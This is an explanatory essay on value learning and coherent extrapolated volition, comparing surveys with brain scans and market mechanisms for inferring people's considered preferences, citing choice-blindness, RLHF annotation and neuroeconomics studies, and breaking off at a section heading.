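# Brain scans and prediction markets as alternatives to surveys for learning what people want

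## Why look for people's considered preferences without asking them

Value learning is a branch of AI research that tries to build systems that infer what people want from evidence, instead of giving them a fixed goal. The evidence can be what people say, what they buy, or which of two answers they rate higher. Some theorists think such a system should look beyond what people want now to their considered preferences, which are what they would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking the matter through. The obvious way to find out what people want is to ask them in a survey or an interview, but researchers could also try to read preferences from brain activity or set up markets whose prices forecast what people would conclude on reflection.

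Both alternatives came up in arguments over coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under CEV, an advanced AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky did not settle how to collect the facts about people that this requires. In an online discussion, one reader suggested interviewing a broad sample of humanity, building one or more theories to explain their answers, and asking the interviewees to approve the result, with further rounds if they refused. Another reader was sure this was the wrong method and, when pressed for a better one, suggested brain scans and well-designed markets, off the cuff and without details. The details have to come from elsewhere, mostly neuroeconomics (the study of how brains make economic choices) and research on market design.

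### What CEV asks for

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduced the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, since he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who knows this and gives Fred box A does what he asked without helping him.

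CEV requires much more extrapolation than working out what a better-informed Fred would choose. Yudkowsky's target is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish to be, and had matured together rather than each alone. He illustrates the third condition with a second story about Fred, who decides to kill a man called Steve and explains that Steve hurts others. Looking inside Fred's mind reveals that he hates Steve and that the explanation is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if his hatred faded he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. An interviewer would struggle to reach that verdict, because Fred would answer with the rationalisation.

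The "coherent" in the name refers to agreement between people after extrapolation. Yudkowsky thought a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%, so he did not have a majority vote in mind. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference article on the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone, on reflection, might want not to be turned into paperclips, but no amount of reflection would bring them to agree on pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

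Yudkowsky also graded extrapolations by distance. An extrapolation is short-distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, medium-distance if agreement would take long education and argument, and long-distance if the present-day person would find it incomprehensible. Asking people can confirm a short-distance extrapolation ("would you rather have box B, given that the diamond is in it?"), but is no use for a long-distance one. Yudkowsky mentioned a complete readout of a person's brain state, or failing that an approximate model of their mind, as possible input to the process. He labelled the step that turns this input into a volition "something complicated".

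### Saying, choosing, enjoying, and wanting on reflection

Suppose a smoker, Anna, tells her friends that she wants to quit. That is her stated preference. She still buys a packet most mornings, so an economist who looked only at her purchases would infer a revealed preference for smoking. Her enjoyment doesn't match either preference, because she loves the first cigarette with her coffee but hardly notices the rest. What she would want on reflection is a separate question. Given accurate figures on the risks and a month to think, she might want to quit altogether, or she might decide to keep the one with her coffee.

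These differences change what counts as helping her. A helper guided by her purchases would keep the cupboard stocked with cigarettes, one guided by her words would hide them, and one guided by her pleasure would bring her a single cigarette with breakfast. A helper guided by her considered preference, unlike the others, would first have to work out what that preference is.

In cases like Anna's, a person's words often do express their considered view, and their purchases are a lapse. As Yudkowsky put it, people want things they don't want to want. But smokers also learn to tell doctors "I want to quit", and that stated wish may hold up no better under reflection than the habit does.

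Arbital draws similar distinctions using a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking fits all three preferences. A helper could serve what the diner picks when all three toppings are on offer, what neurotransmitters suggest the diner would enjoy most, or what the diner would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. Serving what someone would enjoy most isn't always helpful, because a vegetarian might enjoy pepperoni most.

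### Where survey answers go wrong

AI developers already learn people's preferences by asking them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r, so that the scores predict the annotators' picks. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, puts the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). Equal scores give even odds, and a two-point lead gives A about an 88% chance. Wu (2026) argues in *Aligning to Illusions* that RLHF in practice also rests on the assumption that the scores would be the same with other annotators, wordings and settings.

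Researchers whom Wu cites found that simple changes of wording or display shift annotators' preferences. In an older study, the best-known demonstration of a display effect, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had people compare four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave position as a reason. The position of answer options on a questionnaire may affect people's choices in the same way.

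Another problem with asking people what they want is that their answers usually have no consequences for them. Anna can tell an interviewer that she would pay a month's wages for a course that ended her craving for cigarettes, without ever having to pay. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) note in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* that psychologists have long worried that people's words often fail to predict their actions. Economists have often dismissed stated preferences entirely in favour of market decisions. That goes too far when the aim is to learn considered preferences, because Anna's market decision is to buy cigarettes, which doesn't show that she would rather not crave them.

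Acting on survey answers would give people a reason to answer seriously, but also a reason to distort their answers. If Anna believes that a survey will set the tobacco tax, she benefits from exaggerating how much the tax would hurt her. If she believes it will decide who gets free nicotine patches, she benefits from exaggerating her wish to quit. An AI that acted on people's answers would give everyone this incentive. This is part of the appeal of a prediction market, which pays people for being right.

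Even a sincere and careful respondent may be mistaken. In experiments on choice blindness, people fail to notice that someone has switched the outcome of their own choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarises the original study, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained the choice while holding the photograph. On three of fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected face instead. Participants missed 87% of the switches at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment ended. Some participants justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

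People might not care much about their taste in faces, so Hall and colleagues tested moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 9. Some statements concerned issues then being debated in Sweden, such as government surveillance of e-mail. As each participant turned the page, a lightly glued slip of paper came away, which reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to read e-mail now appeared to agree that it should be permitted. When the experimenters asked for reasons, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their earlier view. People with stronger opinions were somewhat more likely to notice a reversal,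 but even those who had marked the very end of the scale missed almost a third.

Wu applied the method to AI training. Fifty online participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their picks. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected instead of the one they had picked. Participants missed 91% of the 200 switches. One participant picked a passable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the rejected answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate".

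These rates vary between experiments. *Depolarizing American voters* reports two experiments with altered answers to political questions. Participants corrected 12% of the alterations when the experiment used a paper trick and 41% when it used a computer. Plausibly, people treat their own completed form as evidence of what they think, and trust paper more than software, which they have seen go wrong. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61% of altered answers, though most of them thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

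Wu's 91% shows that asking annotators to explain their picks is a poor check on those picks. It isn't an error rate for training data, because nobody switches the answers in ordinary annotation. Participants in the same study agreed with the existing labels in a widely used preference dataset only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. That is a plainer sign of trouble, though some of the mismatch will be honest disagreement.

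Wu also tested how unreliable answers affect a system that learns from them, by flipping a share of the labels at random and training reward models on the result. Flipping about 16% of labels halved the margin between better and worse answers in a small model, while halving it in a larger model took about 33%. Accuracy, the usual quality check, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were flipped. At 50%, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers worked no better than picking at random, yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Random flips only roughly approximate human error, and at lower rates they probably understate the harm it does. When Wu instead flipped the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest, which is where people are most likely to be unsure, the signal almost vanished.

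Surveys have another fault that better questions cannot fully fix, because somebody has to think of those questions. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want an AI's code to look like. Fred has no answer, and he doesn't know most of the questions that would lead him to one. But he still has wishes that bear on it. He would not want the solar system turned into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a solar system or a paperclip is, and no survey of his village would reveal this.

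### From bad introspection to brain scans

From experiments of this kind, some writers on value learning draw the strong conclusion that people have poor introspective access to their own desires, so a world rebuilt to match their descriptions would miss much of what they want. These writers argue that a value learner should instead look at how the brain produces motivation. *The limits of introspection* supports the premise about poor introspective access, relying on Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people explain their own thinking using theories about what usually causes what, not by observing the process itself.

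The first step is weaker than it looks, because the people in the stockings experiment could have been wrong about why they preferred a pair and still right that they preferred it. Choice blindness comes closer to showing that people can be wrong about their preferences, since they lose track of what they chose. *Introspection, transparency, and desire* reports that philosophers have reached little agreement on whether people can introspect a desire directly or only infer it from evidence about themselves. If people can only infer their desires, an outsider with better evidence could in principle know Anna's desires better than she does, which would strengthen the case for scanning her.

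If a scan indicates that Anna does not want to quit, but she insists that she does, someone has to explain why the scan is right. Researchers learn what a brain signal means by matching it against choices, bids or reports, so a person who distrusts all of those has no way to interpret the scan. Nor could that person check the results later by asking people whether they liked the outcome. Brain data can still correct some of what people say and do, but only by relying on the rest.

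Choice blindness is a particular concern for considered preferences because it can change a preference as well as hide it. Wu cites studies in which switching the face a participant had chosen affected later choices, and reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. Hall and colleagues suspect that their participants were in effect persuading themselves. If a person can argue herself into either side depending on which answer she believes she gave, then thinking the matter through may lead her to different conclusions depending on where she starts, and a better instrument for reading her present state would not solve this problem.

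### What asking does well

Asking people, however, is cheap and can cover any subject they can put into words, and it has become even cheaper. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built an AI interviewer because it reasoned that to learn what people want from AI, "we need to ask people directly". It first tried the interviewer on 1,250 professionals. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, it then interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages in one week of December 2025. No brain-imaging laboratory will match that scale soon. The respondents were volunteers who already used Claude, so the results do not represent humanity as a whole, and Claude also sorted the answers into categories.

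The interviewer asked a fixed list of questions and then followed up on what each person said. Many people began by talking about productivity, but revealed a different wish when asked what they hoped productivity would bring them. For example, someone who wanted AI to handle e-mail turned out to want more time with family. The interview had produced a short-distance extrapolation in Yudkowsky's sense. A good follow-up question makes people think, so the second answer is a little closer to a considered preference than the first.

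Asking people also lets them object. Anna can tell an interviewer that a question is badly put or that the summary of her views is wrong, but she can't argue with a scan in the same way. Yudkowsky gave such objections great weight in dealings between humans. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, because people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of interfering for someone's own good. Being able to object also has some political importance. In an Anthropic survey of Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology should be built and applied. A company would be asking for even more trust if it told those people what they really wanted based on data they couldn't inspect.

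### The two jobs of a replacement

Vallinder's thesis outline in *Preferences* separates the task of determining what a person prefers now from that of extrapolating to what they would prefer with full information. A third task, combining the results across people who still disagree, arises however the first two go. Most complaints about surveys concern the first task, which a brain scan might do better by being harder to fool, or a market by paying for accuracy.

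The reader who rejected interviews as a route to CEV was thinking of the second task. Another participant in that discussion explained why: two people from different cultures may differ much less from each other than either does from the person they would become with more knowledge and more time to think. If so, interviewing more people would measure the differences between them more precisely, but wouldn't show how knowledge and reflection would change them. The defender of interviews answered that extrapolation has to start somewhere and that people's present opinions are a reasonable place. Both points seem right, and one can avoid the second task only by giving up on finding people's considered preferences. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel largely did this with "coherent aggregated volition", which combines what people want now, more or less unchanged.

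A replacement for surveys has to both measure people's present preferences and extrapolate from them, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. An instrument that perfectly measured Anna's craving as she lit a cigarette would capture her present preference, but someone would still have to work out what she would want after a month to consider the facts.

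## Predicting choices from brain activity

Researchers can interpret brain signals only after matching them against choices, bids or reports. They therefore start with simple things such as snacks, where they can offer people real choices and compare those choices with the scans.

### From a scan to a prediction

Suppose researchers want to predict which snacks Anna would choose. They put her in an fMRI scanner and show her pictures of snacks one at a time. The scanner divides her brain into small cubes called voxels, often three millimetres across, and tracks the blood oxygen in each. Blood oxygen is an indirect measure of nerve cell activity. It changes over several seconds and can take more than twenty to settle, so the researchers leave a gap after each picture.

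They then need to know what Anna wants. They might let her choose one snack from each of several pairs, or bid money for snacks, and tell her that they will pick one of her decisions at random and carry it out. This gives her a reason to take every decision seriously.

Next, a computer fits a model that gives each voxel a weight, adds up the weighted activity to get a score for each snack, and predicts that Anna will choose the snack with the higher score. The researchers then test the model on snacks they left out of the fit. They need this test because a brain has far more voxels than Anna has choices. If she makes 48 choices and the model can use 45,000 voxels, activity in some voxels will match her choices by luck. A model built on those voxels could reproduce all 48 choices and still predict the next one no better than a coin toss. A stricter test leaves out people as well as snacks,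 fitting the model to one group's brain activity and predicting what another group wants.

### Why it pays to bid truthfully

Anna's choice between two snacks shows which one she prefers, but not by how much. A bid shows how much she values a snack, provided she bids what it is worth to her. If she had to pay whatever she bid, she would bid less and hope for a bargain. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction removes this incentive by setting the price independently of her bid.

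Suppose a chocolate bar is worth $3 to Anna. She writes down a bid, and the experimenter then draws a price at random between $0 and $5. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the bar at the drawn price. If it is higher, she keeps her money. If she bids $2 and the price is $2.50, she misses a bar she would have been glad to buy. If she bids $4 and the price is $3.50, she pays 50 cents more than the bar is worth to her. A bid of $3 gets her the bar at every price she would be happy to pay and at no other.

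Anna's average gain from a bid of b dollars is (3b − b²/2)/5, which is 90 cents for a bid of $3 and 80 cents for a bid of $2 or $4. Truthful bidding is best, but bidding a dollar too high or too low loses her only ten cents on average, so the auction gives her little reason to be precise. Bidders also may not work out the best strategy on their own. Krajbich (2011), in a doctoral thesis on neuroeconomics, notes that experimenters commonly tell them that truthful bids pay best.

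The auction rewards Anna for being honest about what she would pay today. It would work equally well for cigarettes, and she would probably bid high for a packet if she had not smoked since the morning.

### One hundred snacks

In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013) tested whether brain activity predicts people's choices even when they are not choosing anything during the scan. Some economists see little point in using a scan to predict a choice they could observe, but the researchers wanted a method for cases where nobody can observe the choice, such as what people would pay to prevent environmental damage.

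Thirty-five people who had eaten nothing for four hours looked at pictures of 100 snacks in a brain scanner. Each picture appeared three times, for 2.75 seconds each time. To make the pictures matter, the experimenters told participants that they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one snack at the end. Participants learned only after the scan that they would choose between pairs of the snacks, and that one of these choices might decide what they ate. Finally, they rated how much they liked each snack, from −3 to 3. The experimenters excluded eight people who had moved their heads too much in the scanner, which left 27.

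For the first ten participants, each snack could appear in several pairs, and the model predicted well over 80% of choices. The researchers doubted this result and found the cause. Among 45,000 voxels, there is probably one that responded strongly to the pretzels and to nothing else. The model can use that voxel to identify the pretzels. Once it has learned that a person picks pretzels over crisps and crisps over raisins, it can predict pretzels over raisins even if the scan contains no information about how much the person likes them. The other 17 participants therefore saw each snack in only one of 50 pairs. The same error could inflate the results of any study that tests a model on options that also appeared in its training data.

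For each pair, the model took the difference in each voxel's response to the two snacks, multiplied it by that voxel's weight, and added up the results to get a number d. It put the probability of choosing the first snack at 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), the same curve that reward models use for annotators' picks. The researchers chose the weights with LASSO, which maximises the fit to the known choices minus a penalty, λ times the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, typically leaving only about twenty voxels. They fitted the model to 48 of a person's pairs, predicted the other two, and repeated this until they had predicted all 50.

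On average, the model predicted 61.3% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Its accuracy ranged from 44% for one person to 76% for another. It did significantly better than chance for nine of the 17 people, averaging 68%, and averaged 54% for the other eight. When the predicted probability of a choice rose by ten percentage points, the nine made that choice about eight points more often, but the other eight showed no such relationship. The researchers checked whether attentiveness, strength of preference or head movement explained the difference between the two groups, and none did.

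Some of this split is probably luck. With only 50 predictions per person, chance alone moves a score by about seven points either way. If the model had been 61% accurate for everyone, the nine people with the highest scores would still have averaged about 66%.

Predicting a group's average ratings was easier, perhaps because individual noise cancels out. Using the average brain activity of all 27 people, the model correctly predicted whether a new snack's average rating would be above or below the median 73% of the time. When Smith and colleagues fitted the model to about half the people and tested it on new snacks and the other half, accuracy fell to 60%. The model was also overconfident, giving its predictions an average probability of 80%. The link between brain activity and liking partly carries over from one group of people to another, but not enough for a model to predict newcomers'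 preferences reliably without first learning from their own choices.

An earlier experiment by Levy and colleagues (2011) also used passive viewing. As Smith and colleagues describe it, participants first decided whether to play lotteries, which allowed the researchers to find the areas of each person's brain involved in valuing things. Participants then looked at goods such as DVDs, CDs and stationery, and later chose twice between every possible pair. Activity in the areas found with lotteries predicted these choices, so the result did not depend on one kind of good. But every few pictures, participants also had to decide whether to buy an item, which may have led them to treat the other pictures as offers too. The researchers also did not test their predictions on a separate set of items. Smith and colleagues attempted a harder task and still did modestly better. Their accuracy of about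 61% is also typical of similar work. For example, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012), in *Appearance Matters*, predicted choices between food packages with an accuracy of up to 61.2%.

Smith and colleagues used activity from the whole brain, and their predictions were less accurate when they used only two regions known for their role in valuation. They point out that activity related to attention or arousal also tends to rise with value and can improve a prediction, so it is unclear whether the model detects a preference or something that accompanies it.

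They did not test whether scans add anything to what people say. Their data suggest that scans would add little for snacks, because participants chose the snack they rated higher 85 to 90% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates how well ratings predict choices, since people gave the ratings after choosing and may have wanted to be consistent. Even so, asking Anna which snacks she likes would work much better than scanning her brain. The case for scanning therefore depends on questions that people answer less reliably than questions about snacks.

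### Taxing people whose answers don't match their scans

People have a reason to understate what a shared good is worth to them when their answer determines how much they pay. Suppose some neighbours want to hire a security guard, and each will pay in proportion to what they say the guard is worth to them. Everyone benefits from the guard whether or not they pay, so each neighbour gains by understating the value. If enough of them do, they won't hire a guard who would have been worth the money.

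Economists have proved that no rule based only on what people report can meet four desirable conditions at once: the group buys the good exactly when its total value exceeds its cost, each person does best by reporting honestly whatever the others do, the payments cover the cost exactly, and nobody expects to lose by taking part. Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, avoided this limit by adding brain scans to the reports.

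In each of 50 rounds, a participant in the scanner saw how many dollars an imaginary public good would be worth to them. The amount was either low ($0 to $2) or high ($8 to $10), and the good cost $5 per group member. The participant then reported a low or a high value, truthfully or not. The group bought the good if the reported values added up to more than its cost. A classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, guessed from the scan whether the participant had seen a low or a high amount. The participant's tax depended on both the report and the guess, as Krajbich sets out in the thesis:

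| | Classifier guesses high | Classifier guesses low |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant reports high** | pays $1 | pays $16 |
| **Participant reports low** | pays $30 | receives $20 |

Everyone in the group then paid or received the same further amount, so that the taxes added up to the cost of the good.

Participants whose reports disagree with the classifier pay heavily, even though the classifier is often wrong. If it is right 60% of the time, someone with a high value who reports it honestly pays 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $16 = $7 on average, while a lie costs 0.6 × $30 − 0.4 × $20 = $10. At the same accuracy, someone with a low value pays nothing on average for an honest report and $10 for a lie. If the classifier's accuracy is p, honesty is cheaper for a high-value participant when 16 − 15p < 50p − 20, or when p is above about 55%. For a low-value participant, honesty is cheaper even if the classifier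 guesses at random.

In a preliminary experiment with 14 people, the classifier was right 60% of the time, and the researchers told the ten participants in the main experiment this figure. Those participants almost always told the truth, correctly reporting their value in 99.5% of the rounds in which it was high and 96.5% of those in which it was low. The groups achieved 93% of the benefit a planner who knew everyone's true value could have achieved. Without brain data, the best possible rule that kept the other three conditions would have achieved 23%.

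The classifier's accuracy had little to do with this success. In the main experiment it was right only 56% of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, so it may have been no better than chance. Participants, who received no feedback, guessed that it was right 64% of the time, and this belief made honesty look profitable. The researchers had also shown them calculations proving that honesty paid best, so some may have just followed advice. People might stop being honest if they learned the classifier's real accuracy. The promise that nobody expects to lose by taking part also depends on an accuracy of about 60%.

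The values were also artificial. Participants had just read a dollar amount on a screen, and the classifier had to guess whether it was large or small. Krajbich and colleagues could train it because they had assigned the amounts themselves. Nobody knows how much each neighbour values a real security guard, and asking them would bring back the original problem. Researchers could instead train a classifier on truthful bids for ordinary goods, such as chocolate bars, but they would have to assume that the brain responds to a valued guard in the same way.

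Still, the experiment suggests a use for scans that are too crude to replace a survey. With even a weak independent signal, people could be penalized for exaggerating their wishes to an AI. Krajbich and colleagues suggest that pupil width might work instead of a scan, as long as it carries some information about value. In a Caltech announcement, Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, imagined scanning a random sample of the people who would benefit from a new highway instead of holding a vote on whether to fund it.

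### Forecasting a market from thirty brains

Rangel's highway would require scans of a few people to represent the wishes of many. Neuroforecasting researchers try something similar with consumer markets, using the average brain activity of a small group to predict what a much larger group will buy, watch or fund. In an early example, Gregory Berns and Sara Moore scanned teenagers listening to clips of songs. Average activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small, deep brain region that responds to the prospect of reward, forecast how often people downloaded the songs over the following years, but the teenagers' average ratings of the songs did not. In a later study by Venkatraman and colleagues, however, both average ratings and accumbens activity forecast how advertisements affected sales.

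In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) tested two earlier sets of brain scans against new samples of people online. In the first set, participants had decided whether to fund 36 film projects from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, knowing that one decision would count for real. In the second, they had watched 32 YouTube clips and could skip the rest of each one. After exclusions, the first set had usable data from 32 people and the second from 33. The researchers asked 2,956 people online to choose between the film projects and 992 to say whether they would keep watching the clips.

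Accumbens activity forecast the online results in both experiments. With activity in the medial prefrontal cortex held constant, a film project that produced accumbens activity one standard deviation above average was 0.66 standard deviations more popular online. The figure for the clips was 0.51. The scanned people's own choices did worse:

| Share of the variation in online popularity that each measure accounts for | Film projects | Video clips |
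|---|---|---|
| Choices of the scanned people | 10% | under 1% |
| Their brain activity (two regions) | 25% | 22% |
| Both together | 31% | 23% |

To explain this, Genevsky and colleagues split the value of an option into a part that most people share and a part specific to each person. They link the shared part to quick emotional responses, which involve the nucleus accumbens. They link the personal part to memories, circumstances and longer-term considerations, which come in later, involve the medial prefrontal cortex, and differ more from person to person. A person's final choice reflects both parts. In a small sample, the personal part adds noise to the forecast, or biases it if the sample is unlike the market.

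Two further results support this account. Genevsky and colleagues ranked the online participants by how closely they matched the scanned group in age, education and other characteristics. The scanned group's choices forecast the choices of less similar participants less accurately, but the group's accumbens activity forecast the choices of the most and least similar quarters about equally well. Prefrontal activity had predicted the scanned people's individual choices, but it did not forecast online popularity in either experiment.

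If this account is right, the brain signal that carries over best from thirty people to three thousand comes from the response that precedes reflection. That is more useful to marketers than to anyone looking for considered preferences. Many smokers share Anna's brief interest when they see a cigarette. They differ more in how they judge that interest after thinking about their lungs, their children and the price, and neuroforecasting works by leaving those differences out.

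The "markets" in this study were also close to being surveys, because the online participants only stated which projects or clips they preferred. Their answers correlated only weakly with what had happened on the real sites (0.12 for the film projects and 0.24 for the clips), and neither correlation was statistically significant. The online samples were new, but the scans came from studies that had already reported successful forecasts, so the study did not test whether scans of a new group of people would predict as well.

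*Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, from January 2026, does use new recordings, but with EEG. In the experiment, 28 people watched entrepreneurs pitch for money. The researchers measured frontal alpha asymmetry, the difference in a slow electrical rhythm between the left and right sides of the forehead. Averaged over the viewers, it correlated at 0.66 with the amount each entrepreneur raised. The viewers' own predictions of who would get a deal correlated at 0.46, which was not statistically significant.

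The reported significance levels imply only about fourteen pitches, so these figures are weak evidence that brain activity predicts better than viewers do. The true correlation for the EEG measure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, and the true figure for the viewers' predictions might well be higher. The choice of measure is also a concern. *From metric to model*, a September 2026 overview of the field, describes an earlier EEG study that tested whether three rhythms, including alpha, were related to how much people would pay. Only gamma, a much faster rhythm, was significantly related. When different studies get positive results with different rhythms, some of those results are probably due to chance.

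### Reliability, sample size and harder questions

A value learner that relied on brain scans would need a person's results to be similar from one week to the next. None of the experiments described here tested this by scanning people again on another day. In 2020, Maxwell Elliott and colleagues pooled 90 experiments that had measured the test-retest reliability of brain activity during fMRI tasks, and found a discouraging average of about 0.4. On this scale, 1 means that people keep exactly the same position relative to one another from one scan to the next, and 0 means that the first scan is no help in predicting the second.

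That figure concerns differences between people, such as whether Anna's accumbens responds more strongly than her neighbour's. Smith and colleagues compared one person's responses to different snacks, and the differences between those responses could be stable even if their overall strength varied from day to day. But nobody has shown this stability in their experiment, and a model fitted to Anna on Monday might need refitting on Friday. Genevsky and colleagues report that accumbens responses to the same items were correlated across people, at about 0.4 in each experiment, but this correlation doesn't measure whether one person's brain responds the same way twice.

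Genevsky and colleagues also estimate that 20 to 25 people are enough for a forecast. They repeatedly drew smaller samples from their own participants, and the accumbens result became statistically significant at 14 people for the film projects and 23 for the clips. However, both groups they sampled from had already shown a positive result in the full data. Scanning more people also would not fix the shortage of items, because a forecast about film projects would still rest on 36 data points.

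The largest gap is between what researchers have tested and what a value learner would most want to know. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, an fMRI study from 2015, moved closer to political questions by looking at proposals to protect the environment. Economists usually value such proposals by contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay. The researchers found no clear correlation between these answers and activity in the brain's valuation areas, although earlier studies had found that donations to charity and laboratory public-goods games engage much the same areas as private purchases. They suggest that no common pattern appeared in the group because people may have used different mental strategies to come up with a figure.

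People could conclude either that the survey answers were never real valuations or that caring about a distant forest doesn't look like wanting a snack on a brain scan, depending on whether they distrust surveys or scanners. A real choice can settle such a dispute about snacks, but few people ever get to buy a forest's protection on their own.

Researchers can give some moral choices real consequences. *Neurocomputational mechanisms at play when weighing concerns for extrinsic rewards, moral values, and social image* (2019) describes an experiment in which people in a scanner accepted or rejected offers. Some offers would earn them between one and eight euros but also send money to an organisation they disapproved of. Others would have them give up money to benefit an organisation they approved of. Observers watched some of the decisions. A model trained on such choices would predict what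 people do when a few euros are at stake and someone may be watching, which could differ from what they think is right.

Smith and colleagues anticipated the objection that nobody can check a prediction about a choice people never get to make. They reply that economists routinely extrapolate in this way, and that such a prediction deserves reasonable confidence if the link between brain activity and choice has held across a wide range of cases, including some similar to the one in question. So far, researchers have tested the link mainly on snacks, consumer goods and entertainment. To meet the same standard for considered preferences, they would need cases in which people had learned the facts, thought the matter through and reached a conclusion, and would then train a model to predict those conclusions from earlier scans.

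## What a brain signal of value measures, and whether it can be compared between people

When a computer predicts from a scan that Anna will take the chocolate, the brain activity it uses might reflect how strongly the chocolate attracts her, how much she would enjoy it, or whether she thinks she ought to have it. These usually agree for chocolate but often differ for cigarettes, and a system learning her values would serve her badly if it confused them. Weighing her wishes against other people's also requires knowing whether a strong signal in her brain means as much as an equally strong one in someone else's.

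### Wanting, liking and approving

People mostly want what they expect to like, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge showed that wanting and liking depend on different brain circuits. *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished philosophy paper, summarises the animal experiments that Berridge reviewed with Morten Kringelbach. Rats smack their lips when they enjoy a taste, as human infants do, so researchers can measure enjoyment separately from appetite. When researchers stimulate one region of the ventral striatum, the part of the brain that contains the nucleus accumbens, an animal shows more enjoyment of its food but doesn't eat more. Suppressing that region reduces the enjoyment without changing how much the animal eats. Stimulating a different region makes the animal eat more vigorously and work harder for food, but it doesn't show more signs of pleasure.

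A few older experiments provide human evidence too. Patients with electrodes near the striatum could press a button to give themselves a brief current, and they pressed it almost continually, sometimes ignoring everything else. Later reviewers noticed that the patients had shown little enjoyment and had mostly reported an urge to press the button again, although researchers had announced that they had found the brain's pleasure centre. *Liking versus Wanting* also gives a milder example, in which the writer is bored with solitaire and decides to stop playing, but starts another game anyway.

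The signals neuroeconomists look for probably reflect wanting more than liking, because researchers find them by matching brain activity to choices and bids. Whatever moves people to choose will show up in such a signal, whether or not they enjoy what they get. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), acknowledge in a footnote that value inferred from choices covers only wanting. Researchers could instead train a model on ratings of enjoyment, but then they would have to trust those ratings.

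In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argues for focusing on liking, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. He calls the idea a preliminary conjecture. It gives the right answer for the solitaire player but does less well with Anna's first cigarette of the day, which she loves and might still decide to give up. It also misses things that people neither enjoy nor feel drawn to but would not want to have skipped, such as sitting up all night with a dying parent.

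In such cases, people's approval of what they are doing seems to be what matters. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2011), proposed in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that neurons' firing rates could provide a unit for people's preferences. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that he would be "very worried" that these rates measured something closer to wanting, when coherent extrapolated volition should take something closer to approving as its input.

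### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of this kind of approval in 1971. He described an unwilling addict who craves a drug but wants to be free of the craving. The craving is a first-order desire, a desire for some thing or action. The wish to be free of it is a second-order desire, because its object is another desire. Frankfurt contrasted this person with a willing addict, who has the same craving and is happy to have it. A scan that measured only the strength of the craving could give the same result for both, even though only the unwilling addict would welcome a cure.

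Sotala uses the unwilling addict to argue that a list of someone's choices is a poor definition of what they value, because it leaves out conflicts of this kind. He also cites an experiment in which small children point at either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will get the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often still point at the five treats. A value learner that relied on their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats, and a model trained to predict those choices from brain scans would repeat the mistake.

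Second-order desires presumably have a basis in the brain too, but to find it researchers need a task that brings them out. They could, for example, offer Anna a real chance to pay for a treatment that stops her craving, and train a model on that decision instead of on her choice of cigarettes. *Maximizing well-being and agency on the basis of interpersonal comparison* (2023), a progress report from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, describes a similar state-funded project that plans to measure "aspiration" from brain activity, starting from Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires. The researchers had decided on the general direction of the experimental task but did not yet report results from it.

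CEV needs the approval people would give after reflection, and even a good measure of their current second-order desires would not capture that. Someone brought up to believe that dancing is sinful, for example, might love to dance, wish she didn't, and drop that wish after a year away from home.

### Whether the goal-directed system holds a person's values

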